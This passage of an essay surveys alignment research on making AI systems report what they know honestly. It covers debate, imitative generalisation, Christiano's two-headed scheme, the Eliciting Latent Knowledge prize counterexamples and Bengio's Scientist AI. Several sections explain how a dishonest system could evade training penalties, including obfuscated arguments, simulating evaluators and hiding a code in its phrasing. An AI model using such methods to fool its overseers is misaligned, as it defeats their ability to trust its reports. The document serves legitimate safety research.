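A dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting an easy question into very hard ones. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it, so the judge has nothing to reject. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020. An alternative from 2024 avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument in a form people can judge. The software author would then have to document how and why every part of the code works, which loses most of the saving.

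Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of debate instead. One system, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither system can find the flaw in the prover's argument, the estimator can give the doubtful claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The estimator therefore wins, so the prover gains nothing by making its argument impossible to follow.

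In prover-estimator debate, an honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does. An honest prover can also provably always win against a dishonest estimator, provided that the prover can find a "stable" way to split the question. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on its conclusion. Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its independent steps to be right. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 90 per cent chance, but if each has a 99 per cent chance, this falls to about 37 per cent. People can rarely estimate probabilities that precisely, so the protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct. Good test coverage for software is more stable, since many tests together can show that the code probably works even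 if the estimator doubts each one.

The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version of July 2026 uses a different definition. But the proofs concern idealised debaters. Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results on standard datasets as "some positive signs".

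This is a good reply to the worry that a dishonest system could win by confusing everyone, but it does not cover the knowledge Christiano was worried about. The main results apply to questions where someone can prove the answer, whether yes or no, in a way that a limited procedure can check by consulting human judgement. The weather reporter's intuition about sunshine may have no such proof. The prover could point out that the pattern also predicts the next hour's temperature, which people can verify, but it might not be able to explain why the pattern means sunshine. The protocol would then reject a true answer. This is safe for the people asking, but Christiano's concern about competition remains, because a rival system could act on the same intuition without having to defend it.

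The guarantee is also limited to questions from a given distribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if training leads the first debater to answer almost all of those questions correctly. They do not show how the same system would answer other kinds of question without an opponent, which is the situation in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. Developers could keep holding debates after training, though this would take extra resources, but those debates would help only with questions that the method can settle.

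### Proofs a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to having an evaluator who never makes mistakes. Mathematicians can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a computer then checks every step. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model also wrote a Lean version of each argument. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten Lean proofs contained the word "sorry", which Lean users write to mark an unproved step.

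On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after somebody identified a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could contain problems.

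Developers would get very different feedback from these two kinds of result. If they reward a model for proofs that Lean accepts, predicting which arguments mathematicians find convincing doesn't increase its reward. If they reward it for manuscripts that readers accept, a manuscript with an unnoticed sign error gets the same reward as a correct one. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already described research-level proofs whose correctness is hard to establish without expert review. None of this suggests that the model had detected the sign error, which may have been an honest mistake.

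Lean solves only part of the problem. It checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches the theorem described in the manuscript. A model could prove an easier result than the one the manuscript describes, and only a careful reader would notice. Lean also cannot show how a model found a proof. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

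Mathematicians could machine-check many more of the manuscripts, and OpenAI plans to add further Lean versions. This is possible because a proof contains everything a checker needs. The weather report, however, does not contain a record of the sunshine, and a transcript of what Alice says does not contain her thoughts. In those cases, even a perfect check of the reasoning would not show whether its premises are true.

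### Selecting systems by their answers alone

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint blamed the practice of selecting systems by their answers. Machine learning succeeds because it is often easier to recognise a good solution than to design one. Nobody knows how to write a program from first principles that distinguishes cats from dogs, but anyone can label the pictures used to test it. Flint argued that this advantage disappears for honesty, because people cannot recognise honesty from answers alone and have to look inside the system.

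Friedl and colleagues' theorem supports the first part of this argument. If developers know nothing about a system except its answers in training, and know of no reason why training would favour honest systems, they cannot be certain that it is honest. Flint's suggestion that they have to give up search is less clearly right. One commenter pointed out that even a system with a carefully designed architecture changes when it reads a book, and what it learns may be as hard to understand as anything found by search. Flint replied that he wanted people to design the basic architecture, and that a good one would probably still use search to find explanations and plans. The commenter, who worked on a hand-written learning algorithm that people could read, answered that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem there.

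Christiano was more hopeful about design in the long run, because AI systems might do the designing, using large amounts of computing power. He still preferred to prepare for a future in which search remains ahead of design. Developers who keep using search can also make training more likely to produce an honest system than a dishonest one with the same score.

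## Changing the prior so that honest answers cost less

In Christiano's illustrative count, the intended policy takes 9,000 more bits to describe than the instrumental policy. Perfect labels cannot offset this difference, because both policies predict them equally well. From 2020 onwards, Christiano and others looked for training methods that would penalize the intended policy less or the instrumental policy more.

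### Letting people supply the prior

Christiano made his first proposal, "learning the prior", a month after his essay on inaccessible information. It later became known as imitative generalisation. When developers train a network on one kind of data and use it on another, its answers depend partly on a prior that nobody chose. For instance, training might favour networks with small weights, a bias that may have little to do with what people find plausible.

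Suppose developers want to forecast winter temperatures but have only summer records, in which clear days are warmer than cloudy ones. A network could learn that clear skies always bring warmth, while a person might know that the ground loses heat quickly under a clear sky and that this matters more when nights are long. The summer records fit both ideas, so the network's own prior determines its forecast for a clear day in January.

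Christiano wanted human judgement to settle such cases. Developers would search for a text *Z* that sets out assumptions about how the weather works. A person judges how plausible *Z* is and, taking it as true, predicts individual temperatures. A network *f* learns to imitate these predictions, so nobody has to go through all the records. The developers look for the *Z* that maximises

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log f(y\mid x,Z),$$

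where *D* is the set of summer records, *x* the conditions on a day and *y* its temperature. Training never adjusts *f* to match the recorded temperatures. It adjusts *f* only to match what a person would predict after reading *Z*, so anything the records teach about the weather has to go into *Z*.

If a person gives the text about heat loss a 1 in 10 chance of being right and the text about constant warmth a 1 in 1,000 chance, the heat-loss text starts about 6.6 bits ahead, and it stays ahead if both predict the summer records equally well. People then use the heat-loss text to forecast a random sample of winter days, and a network imitates them on the rest. The step from summer to winter relies on human judgement, so the network only has to handle more winter days of the same kind.

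The method could help with honesty because *Z* could also describe how a world-model relates to human concepts. In the guarded diamond example, *Z* might state that certain variables represent the diamond's position. A network that learns its own translation would end up with whichever one takes fewer bits. Under Christiano's proposal, the network would learn only the world-model, and people would judge the translations. They would presumably reject the translation "the diamond is wherever the guard will say it is", however short it is.

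Christiano thought this might solve the problem of inaccessible information, though he said his post was nowhere close to a convincing argument. The main doubt is about the size of *Z*. If *Z* is a few pages long, the forecasts are only as good as a person could make with a few pages of notes. To compete with an ordinary network, *Z* has to contain everything useful that the network would have learned. Christiano suggested that *Z* could be as large as a library, with AI systems debating what it implies or another model producing the relevant parts on request.

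*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why this would be easier for making predictions than for judging plausibility. A forecaster may need only a small part of *Z* for each question, but judging how likely *Z* is to be true means assessing all of it. A year after his proposal, Christiano thought that *Z* would need to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, thought *Z* would probably end up being the network's weights, in which case people would have to judge the plausibility of billions of numbers.

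Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, although impractical versions would do roughly the right thing. She compared imitative generalisation with "microscope AI", in which researchers train a network and then extract an understandable account of what it has learned. Imitative generalisation searches for such an account directly. If *Z* is the weights, people still have to interpret them, and the two methods are much the same.

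Relying on a network only for familiar kinds of question doesn't rule out rare failures either. A commenter imagined a model that trains on *n* human answers and then answers 10*n* more questions, with a 1/(10*n*) probability of giving a catastrophic answer each time. The model has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average performance, and that developers would need another way to handle failures too rare to appear in training.

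### Two heads that have to agree

In 2021 Christiano tried to remove the disadvantage while still leaving translation to the network. His scheme trains a model with two output heads. The honest head translates the world-model into an answer, and the human-predicting head gives what a person would say. Both heads share the world-model, which accounts for nearly all the bits needed to describe the model.

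Training fills in the model in two stages. The first stage fills in both heads and half of the world-model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. The second fills in the other half, including those facts, on condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly.

The condition saves bits because it rules out most ways of completing the model. If there were 1,024 possible descriptions of people, picking one would take 10 bits. If only one of them made the heads agree, the condition would identify it, and no more bits would be needed. If four did, picking one would take 2 bits, a saving of 8.

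In Christiano's example, the honest head costs 10,000 bits because a random program has a 1 in 2¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ chance of using language correctly. He supposes that the people in a randomly completed world-model have the same chance. Requiring them to agree with the honest head then saves 10,000 bits. With a world-model of *N* bits and a human-predicting head of 1,000, the total is

$$\left(\frac N2+11{,}000\right)+\left(\frac N2-10{,}000\right)=N+1{,}000.$$

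The knowledge of language in the honest head now helps to describe the people, so it pays for itself.

The total is the same as for the instrumental policy alone, so the scheme removes honesty's disadvantage but doesn't make it more likely than imitation. Christiano did not think the scheme could do better. Training can always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other, so the scheme can at most offset the complexity of the honest head.

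The saving could also be smaller. Christiano gave the deliberately silly example of a world-model that follows physics from the big bang until language users evolve and take over. People in such a model might be much more likely than a random program to use language correctly. If their chance were 1 in 2⁶˒⁰⁰⁰, agreement would save only 6,000 bits, and the total would be *N* + 5,000 bits, 4,000 more than for the instrumental policy. Christiano expected to handle such cases by combining the scheme with amplification.

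One commenter calculated that agreement should save 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads. Christiano replied that the saving depends on how rarely the people in the world-model would answer correctly, not on how many bits it takes to look up their answers.

A simplicity prior could in principle lead to the same compression by itself. A short program could store the agreement condition and search for a description of people that meets it. But the program would have to run this enormous search every time someone used it, whereas Christiano's scheme does the search during training.

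For a neural network with starting weights θ₀, he described training as choosing weights θ₁ for the first stage and θ₂ for the finished model. Leaving out scaling factors, the aim is to maximise

$$L(\theta_2)-\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert^2-\lambda C(\theta_2)-\log\int e^{-\lVert\theta'-\theta_1\rVert^2-\lambda C(\theta')}\,d\theta'.$$

Here *L* measures how well the answering head predicts the labels (higher is better), *C* measures how much the heads disagree, and λ sets how strictly they must agree. The squared distances penalize large changes to the weights. The integral measures how many weight settings near θ₁ make the heads agree. If few do, the integral is small, and subtracting its logarithm gives θ₁ credit for the bits saved. Calculating the integral exactly would require a full search for every θ₁, but Christiano was fairly optimistic that alternating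 small updates to θ₁ and θ₂ could approximate it.

### Corrected labels

To favour the honest head, developers need labels that it predicts better than the human-predicting head does. Christiano proposed getting these by labelling some events in two ways. In the simple process, a person on the scene answers a question about the event. In the complex process, people collect camera footage, several witnesses' answers and traces from computers, then work out the best answer with help from AI assistants. Sometimes they discover that the person on the scene was wrong.

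Adding these corrections to ordinary training would not be enough. Suppose the intended policy gives each corrected label 32 times the probability that a predictor of the simple process gives it. Each correction then gives the intended policy a 5-bit advantage, so it overcomes its 9,000-bit disadvantage after more than 1,800 corrections. But a program that predicts the complex process would also get the corrected labels right. If its head takes 2,000 bits and the honest head takes 10,000, it stays 8,000 bits ahead however many corrections the developers add. This program would give the answer the careful labellers would reach, which is wrong whenever they are fooled as well.

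The two-headed scheme can prevent this by changing how many bits the honest head needs. The two heads must agree on a small dataset where the simple process makes no mistakes. The head that gives the answers must also predict a larger dataset that includes the corrections. Christiano assumed 1,000 bits for a head that predicts the simple process, 2,000 for one that predicts the complex process and 10,000 for an honest head.

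| Answering head | Other head | Bits for heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | *N* + 10,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | 2,000 | 0 | *N* + 2,000 |
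| Predicts complex process | Predicts simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over *N* + 1,000 |

The table leaves out answering heads that predict the simple process, because they get the corrections wrong. Of the remaining combinations, the one with the shortest total description uses an honest head to answer and a predictor of the simple process only to check agreement. Using two identical heads does not shorten the description, because they agree whatever the world-model contains.

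Christiano called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic". The last row is the most delicate, because it assumes that the two labelling processes would usually agree in a randomly completed world-model. If their agreement were rare enough to save 1,500 bits, that pair could need only *N* + 500 bits, the lowest total. The complex process must also take more bits to predict than the simple one. Christiano hoped the AI assistants would ensure this, since a model cannot easily simulate others as large as itself. But he worried that predicting even one person efficiently might require similarly complicated methods.

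### Conditions that dishonest programs can use

Hubinger worked with Christiano on the scheme and tried to break it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. For each version, he looked for a dishonest program that the scheme would favor over the honest one. He considered only whether the scheme removes the honest program's disadvantage, leaving aside the corrected labels.

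He observed that one can replace the two heads with a head that answers and a head that checks a condition. A program can then impose any condition on the second stage by adding only the length needed to state it. For example, a dishonest program could require its world-model to predict the second half of every training video from the first. This condition is short, but it could determine most of the world-model, including how people use language.

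An honest program can use the same condition and also require its heads to agree, but agreement may then save very little. If predicting the videos already settles 9,500 of the 10,000 bits about language (an invented figure), the honest head takes 10,000 bits to specify and saves only 500. Hubinger considered this probably the most damaging attack on the original scheme. Even requiring the world-model to be logically consistent could cause some overlap. He suggested imposing conditions over several rounds, so that the honest head could also benefit from what earlier conditions had settled, but he had not worked out whether this would be enough.

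To keep information about the training data out of the prior, he considered requiring the heads to agree on every possible input, with another network searching for inputs where they disagreed. But people cannot answer every possible question, so the condition has to cover only questions that the people in the world-model should understand. This creates what Hubinger called the "rocks for brains" problem. A model of people who understand nothing is very simple, and it meets the condition automatically because there are no questions to check. Because the condition is so easy to meet, it saves almost no bits.

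Hubinger thought this was basically fatal to the revised scheme unless developers could select the questions without consulting the model of people. For example, developers might require the heads to agree on all "basic" facts about the world. He didn't think a simple definition of such facts would be very hard to find, but he did not give one.

A program can also make agreement easier by describing a world in which complicated things never happen. For example, predicting what somebody would say after living for a million years might take many bits. A world-model in which people never choose to live that long saves those bits, and no training data contradicts it. Christiano had suggested holding the honest head fixed while training the heads to agree, so that training could not achieve agreement by simplifying the world. Hubinger worked out a version of this for priors over programs and calculated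 that it would give the intended program a factor-of-two advantage, which might not be enough in severe cases.

The scheme also assumes that specifying which parts of the model belong in which stage adds no complexity. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution to this, but he suggested using networks that can grow, with a penalty proportional to the size of each part.

A commenter objected that many questions have no single honest answer. Someone who asks how to design a chair could receive any of a huge number of true statements, and choosing a useful one requires knowing what they care about. An honest head that chose answers the way people do might have to predict people after all. Christiano suggested using the honest head only to establish the facts, and having AI systems debate which answer was best overall. But he thought other problems were more urgent, and that some of them were very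 likely to make this whole family of approaches fail.

### Penalties on the human simulator

A human simulator can also contain its own model of people. In their report on latent knowledge later that year, Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for ways the simulator's computation differs from a direct translator's that training could penalise. For each penalty, they tried to imagine a case in which the simulator would do better than the translator. Penalties on complexity or computation time fail if the predictor is so large that translation takes more bits or more steps than simulating a person.

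Another idea was to penalise reporters for using results that the predictor calculates late. A direct translator can stop once the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while a human simulator needs the rest of the video, in case a clue appears later. But the penalty can favour the dishonest answer when the robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has worked out whether the robber will take it.

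Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on what each variable means in one particular predictor, while a human simulator needs only the predicted video and so works with many. However, a human simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsensical answers with any other. This takes few bits if the predictor is simple to describe, as a very large physical simulation might be.

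A more sophisticated penalty targets odd patterns across many answers. Suppose that in some situation the predictor gives tampering a 49 per cent chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1 per cent chance. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the method of tampering and think both explanations equally unlikely, so a human simulator reports tampering in about a quarter of all cases and a successful defence in another quarter, but almost never both. A direct translator reports the two as independent, and independent events with those frequencies would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers almost never include both.

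A human simulator could learn to look for such patterns in its own answers and adjust them. It might do this efficiently by using an intermediate-sized model that is accurate enough to identify people's mistakes but much smaller than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample far from conclusive, and thought some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

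### Rewarding informative answers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid a total of $274,000 for 56 of them, including 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples the Center had already listed, but the Center usually found a new counterexample afterwards.

Some entrants proposed penalising uninformative answers. A direct translator can distinguish a real diamond from a hacked camera that shows the same video, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers. If a person would be 90 per cent sure that the diamond was safe, the simulator could answer "safe" nine times out of ten, regardless of what happened.

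To prevent this, developers could reward answers that help another AI system with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help little, but the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing. For instance, choosing between "the diamond is there" and "there is a diamond" conveys one bit without changing the meaning. Requiring consistent yes-or-no answers makes this harder, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that people cannot determine, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers could leave out such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, people cannot determine many relevant facts either.

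Other entrants assumed that a small change in the world should change the answers only slightly. The human simulator had failed this test when the robber's screen went up between camera frames. However, the predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the representation but greatly changes what it describes. Penalising sudden changes in the answers would then count against the direct translator.

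Another proposal was to train a series of gradually larger predictors, each with its own reporter. Translation should be easy for the smallest predictor, and adapting an honest reporter to the next predictor might take fewer bits than replacing it with a human simulator. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a new way of representing the world alongside the old one. An honest reporter would then need a whole new translation, so simulating people whenever the predictor uses the new representation may take fewer bits.

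None of these methods guarantees honesty. For developers who must act without a guarantee, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter would then need to detect the problem, but the rule would not work if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms.

### Explaining why answers fit together

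Christiano and colleagues also developed a more general form of the two-headed scheme. A reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle, instead of a diamond's exact arrangement of particles. Training would then search for an arrangement that fits these facts and use it to answer other questions. This might take fewer bits than describing everything people believe about diamonds. But a human simulator would fit the same facts, so the developers would need a short way to exclude it from the search. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether there is one.

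Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2021) presents finding out why a reporter's answers are consistent as its most exciting direction. People expect a diamond that is in the vault after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers are consistent in this way because the predictor's own variables are. For instance, the variable for the diamond's position at ten minutes might be strongly connected to the one for eleven. A human simulator's answers are consistent because the simulator looks for explanations that people would find consistent. If developers could trace the source of the consistency, they could reward reporters whose answers are consistent because of the predictor's structure.

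This would make cheating harder, because a clever way of appearing consistent would show up as the explanation for the consistency. But the researchers could not yet say exactly what counts as an explanation. They considered treating it as a way to verify consistency faster than by running the whole model on many inputs. One could then prefer reporters with shorter explanations, or estimate how much more likely a given explanation would be if the reporter were matching the predictor's variables to human concepts. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the general problem has a solution that works however the predictor reasons.

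## Separating what people say from what is true in the training data

Christiano's corrected labels cover only events that people have investigated twice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, want to relabel everything a model learns from. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such a network can be honest and have no goals of its own. One condition is that its training data never presents a claim as fact merely because somebody made it.

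### Turning claims into records of claims

Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and much of it is wrong. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with pages that call the Earth flat. A model trained on them would call it flat too, and each additional page would make the error harder to correct. But each page also accurately shows that a particular source made the claim at a particular time. Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun goes round the Earth, but a record that he wrote it is true, and it is evidence about him and about whatever led him to that view.

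The conversion, which Bengio and colleagues call "contextualization", turns each piece of training text into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proved statement. A communication act records what a named source said, where and when. Most text becomes communication acts, and Bengio says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that even the claims in scientific papers should.

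Greetings, matters of taste and moral claims also become communication acts. The data would record that someone said "torture is wrong", and that record is true or false whatever one thinks about ethics. The paper's accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false, so it may not cover everything Christiano wanted to know about human flourishing.

Factual wording is also used to state hypotheses that nobody has checked. These hypotheses are latent variables, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely each one is to be true.

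### From a newspaper to a query

Suppose the *Ashby Courier*, an invented newspaper, prints the sentence "The lead in Ashby's tap water fell by half last year" on 3 March 2025. The conversion would store it as "The *Ashby Courier* stated on 3 March 2025 that the lead in Ashby's tap water fell by half in 2024." This record is true even if the amount of lead rose.

During training, a component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might account for the record, such as "The water company supplied the figure". It must also propose the newspaper's claim itself, worded as a fact: "The lead in Ashby's tap water fell by half in 2024." The Predictor, not the Explainer, gives each statement a probability of being true, and training adjusts the Predictor so that these probabilities fit the rest of the data.

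Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true. The *Courier* would print it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the report raises the chance to 80 per cent. The data also contains laboratory readings, recorded as factual observations, that are eight times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. These change the odds from 4 to 1 in favour to 2 to 1 against, which lowers the probability to one third.

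A resident can then ask the Predictor whether the *Courier* made the claim, and it should answer with a probability close to 1. If the resident asks whether the lead fell by half, it should answer one third. Bengio wants factual wording to give people access to what the AI "really thinks", rather than what a person would say.

Factual observations are rare outside science and mathematics, so the Explainer has to propose the claim behind every assertion. Otherwise, the Predictor might learn little about how to answer factual questions on other subjects. With these claims, the Predictor practises estimating what is true even on subjects where the data contains only what people said.

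### The target of training

The ideal answer to a question is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after updating a prior on all the data:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n).$$

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is any context supplied with it, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. The prior *P*₀ covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others. It strongly favours short programs, much as the universal prior does.

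This raises the earlier worry that the simplest explanation of the data might contain an agent with its own plans. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can describe a malicious agent without being one, and that treating such an agent as plausible would raise the predicted risk of harm. This reply works for an agent that the Predictor describes as part of the world, but it is less convincing for Xu's simulators, who choose the predictions themselves and could choose ones that show no harm.

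Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero for the posterior and positive for any other set of answers, but they do not construct one. They call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on any effects the answers might have. Honesty in this sense does not require reporting everything one believes, and they acknowledge that the trained network might have reached conclusions in its hidden layers that do not appear in its answers.

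The Explainer can also help after training. Suppose the Predictor gives a 60 per cent chance that the water company supplied the *Courier*'s figure. If it did, the claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and if it did not, a 53 per cent chance. The weighted average is again about one third. For harder questions, the system would average over several samples of latent statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that developers do not need to trust the Explainer, as long as the Predictor judges its explanations neutrally.

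### No reward for consequences

A forecast can affect what it predicts. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a Brazil footballer can predict that Brazil will lose, then make the forecast come true by playing badly. If developers rewarded a Predictor whenever its published forecasts came true, training could favour forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict.

Bengio and colleagues therefore want training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause after release, or what anyone expects them to cause. Developers may add the observed effects to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

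The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Suppose that publishing a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, so that the chance of failure is 10 per cent plus half the published figure. The system should look for a forecast *q* that stays accurate once people have read it:

$$q=0.1+0.5q,\qquad\text{so } q=0.2.$$

If several forecasts would work, separate software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit.

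The formal definition requires training to treat futures the same way if they are indistinguishable under the prior. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next year. Swapping heads and tails throughout the description of the future should leave the training score unchanged. Training then gives no advantage to a Predictor whose answers somehow make heads more likely.

This rule also removes the incentive to please users, because nobody rewards the Predictor for answers they like. But training can still produce a human simulator, because a simulator needs no goals and can arise without any consequence being rewarded.

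### What "X is true" has to mean

Developers would use factual wording for measurements and proofs, which careful experts also accept. The Predictor could therefore learn that "the lead fell by half" means "a careful chemist would say that the lead fell by half". Suppose the laboratory's readings had supported the *Courier* only because of an instrument fault that no chemist noticed. If the Predictor can infer the fault from a faint pattern in thousands of hospital records, the two meanings lead to different answers.

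The expert meaning may also take few bits to specify. The Predictor has to model what people say in detail to account for millions of communication acts. Bengio and colleagues claim that one could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions from a good Predictor. As in Christiano's original argument, pointing to this knowledge of what people say may take fewer bits than translating everything the Predictor represents about the world.

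Their case against this outcome rests on two assumptions. The first, "factual latent dominance", is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models typically use facts about the world to explain what people say. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world, and one fact can explain many statements. Facts also constrain one another, whereas different people can make claims that contradict each other. The second, "adequate natural language semantics", is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data justifies it.

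The assumption about facts is not enough without the assumption about language. The Predictor might represent the amount of lead in the water and still treat the sentence about lead as a report of the chemist's opinion. For "X is true" to mean more than "reliable people would assert X", the Predictor must represent the fact separately from opinions about it, and the sentence must refer to the fact. Both conditions must also hold for claims that nobody has measured or proved. Bengio and colleagues accept that skill with language does not guarantee this, and they describe their assumptions as premises that developers should test where possible.

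They expect a statement's meaning to be constrained by the many records it helps explain, an effect they call "semantic anchoring". The same words describe both the *Courier*'s claim and the hypothesis that the claim is true, so using one meaning for both takes fewer bits than using two. That meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a hidden second meaning would fit some of them badly.

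This would probably rule out crude misreadings. If factual wording meant "newspapers say so", measurements would often contradict that reading, and enough contradictions would outweigh any advantage from a shorter description length. But the reading "a careful expert who had seen the measurements would say so" passes all these checks, because such an expert accepts measurements, understands translations and rejects contradictions.

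Bengio and colleagues offer a better answer by requiring latent statements to help explain the data. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the lead fell by half" when the Predictor has to account for the hospital records. The actual amount of lead helps predict what is in people's blood, while the chemists' mistaken opinion does not, so training would favour using the sentence to describe the actual amount. Training lacks this pressure when developers score a reporter only against human labels.

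This helps only if the Predictor uses that sentence to predict the hospital records. The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, and its network may represent the lead in a form that no sentence describes. It could then predict the records well and still use the sentence to stand for what chemists would say. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs might remain in such non-verbal representations and that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

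Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, citing an earlier version of the proposal from 2025. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and the 2026 paper. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies if, for all the developers know, training could produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator. Bengio and colleagues could answer that they require an objective that favours the posterior over every alternative, but nobody has built one that demonstrably does so for facts missing from the data. For now, the theorem's condition seems to hold for any version that developers could actually train.

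### Can people trust the confident answers?

Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety because, at worst, the Predictor fails to output information it has learned. People can trust its confident answers and refuse to take an action when its answer about whether the action is harmful is uncertain.

Bengio and colleagues measure false confidence by comparing the Predictor's answers with the posterior. With a tolerance of 0.1, for instance, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement more than a 95 per cent chance when the posterior gives it less than 90 per cent. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues. But the proof assumes most of what one would want to know, namely that the answers approach the posterior on almost all the questions people ask.

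For uncertain events such as future harm, one proposal is to ask about the probability itself. Whether the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95 is a mathematical question with a definite answer, even if nobody has the computing power to work it out.

Bengio's worst case is a Predictor that confirms only what people could deduce. This is fairly harmless in mathematics, where people who check a proof carefully seldom accept a false theorem. But people who watch the video of the guarded diamond would wrongly deduce that the diamond is safe. A Predictor that simulates them would give the same wrong answer with high confidence, so the rule of trusting confident answers works only if the Predictor interprets factual wording as intended, as a claim about what is true.

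The paper's main safety theorem has a similar weakness. The system uses the Predictor as a guardrail, asking how much an answer or action would raise the risk of some specified harm and blocking it if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if too much risk remains despite the guardrail. The theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

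To define *R*, Bengio and colleagues group untrained Predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can calculate either number directly.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Suppose severe harm occurs only if a guardrail misjudges a chatbot's replies 100 times for each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1 per cent chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰˒⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

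If a Predictor learns the wrong meaning for factual wording, however, its errors share a cause. A Predictor that reports what experts would say lets through every reply whose harm experts would miss. If 1 per cent of trained Predictors had this fault, about 1 per cent would let through every such reply. The theorem would still be true, but *C* or *R* would have to be much larger than Bengio and colleagues hope.

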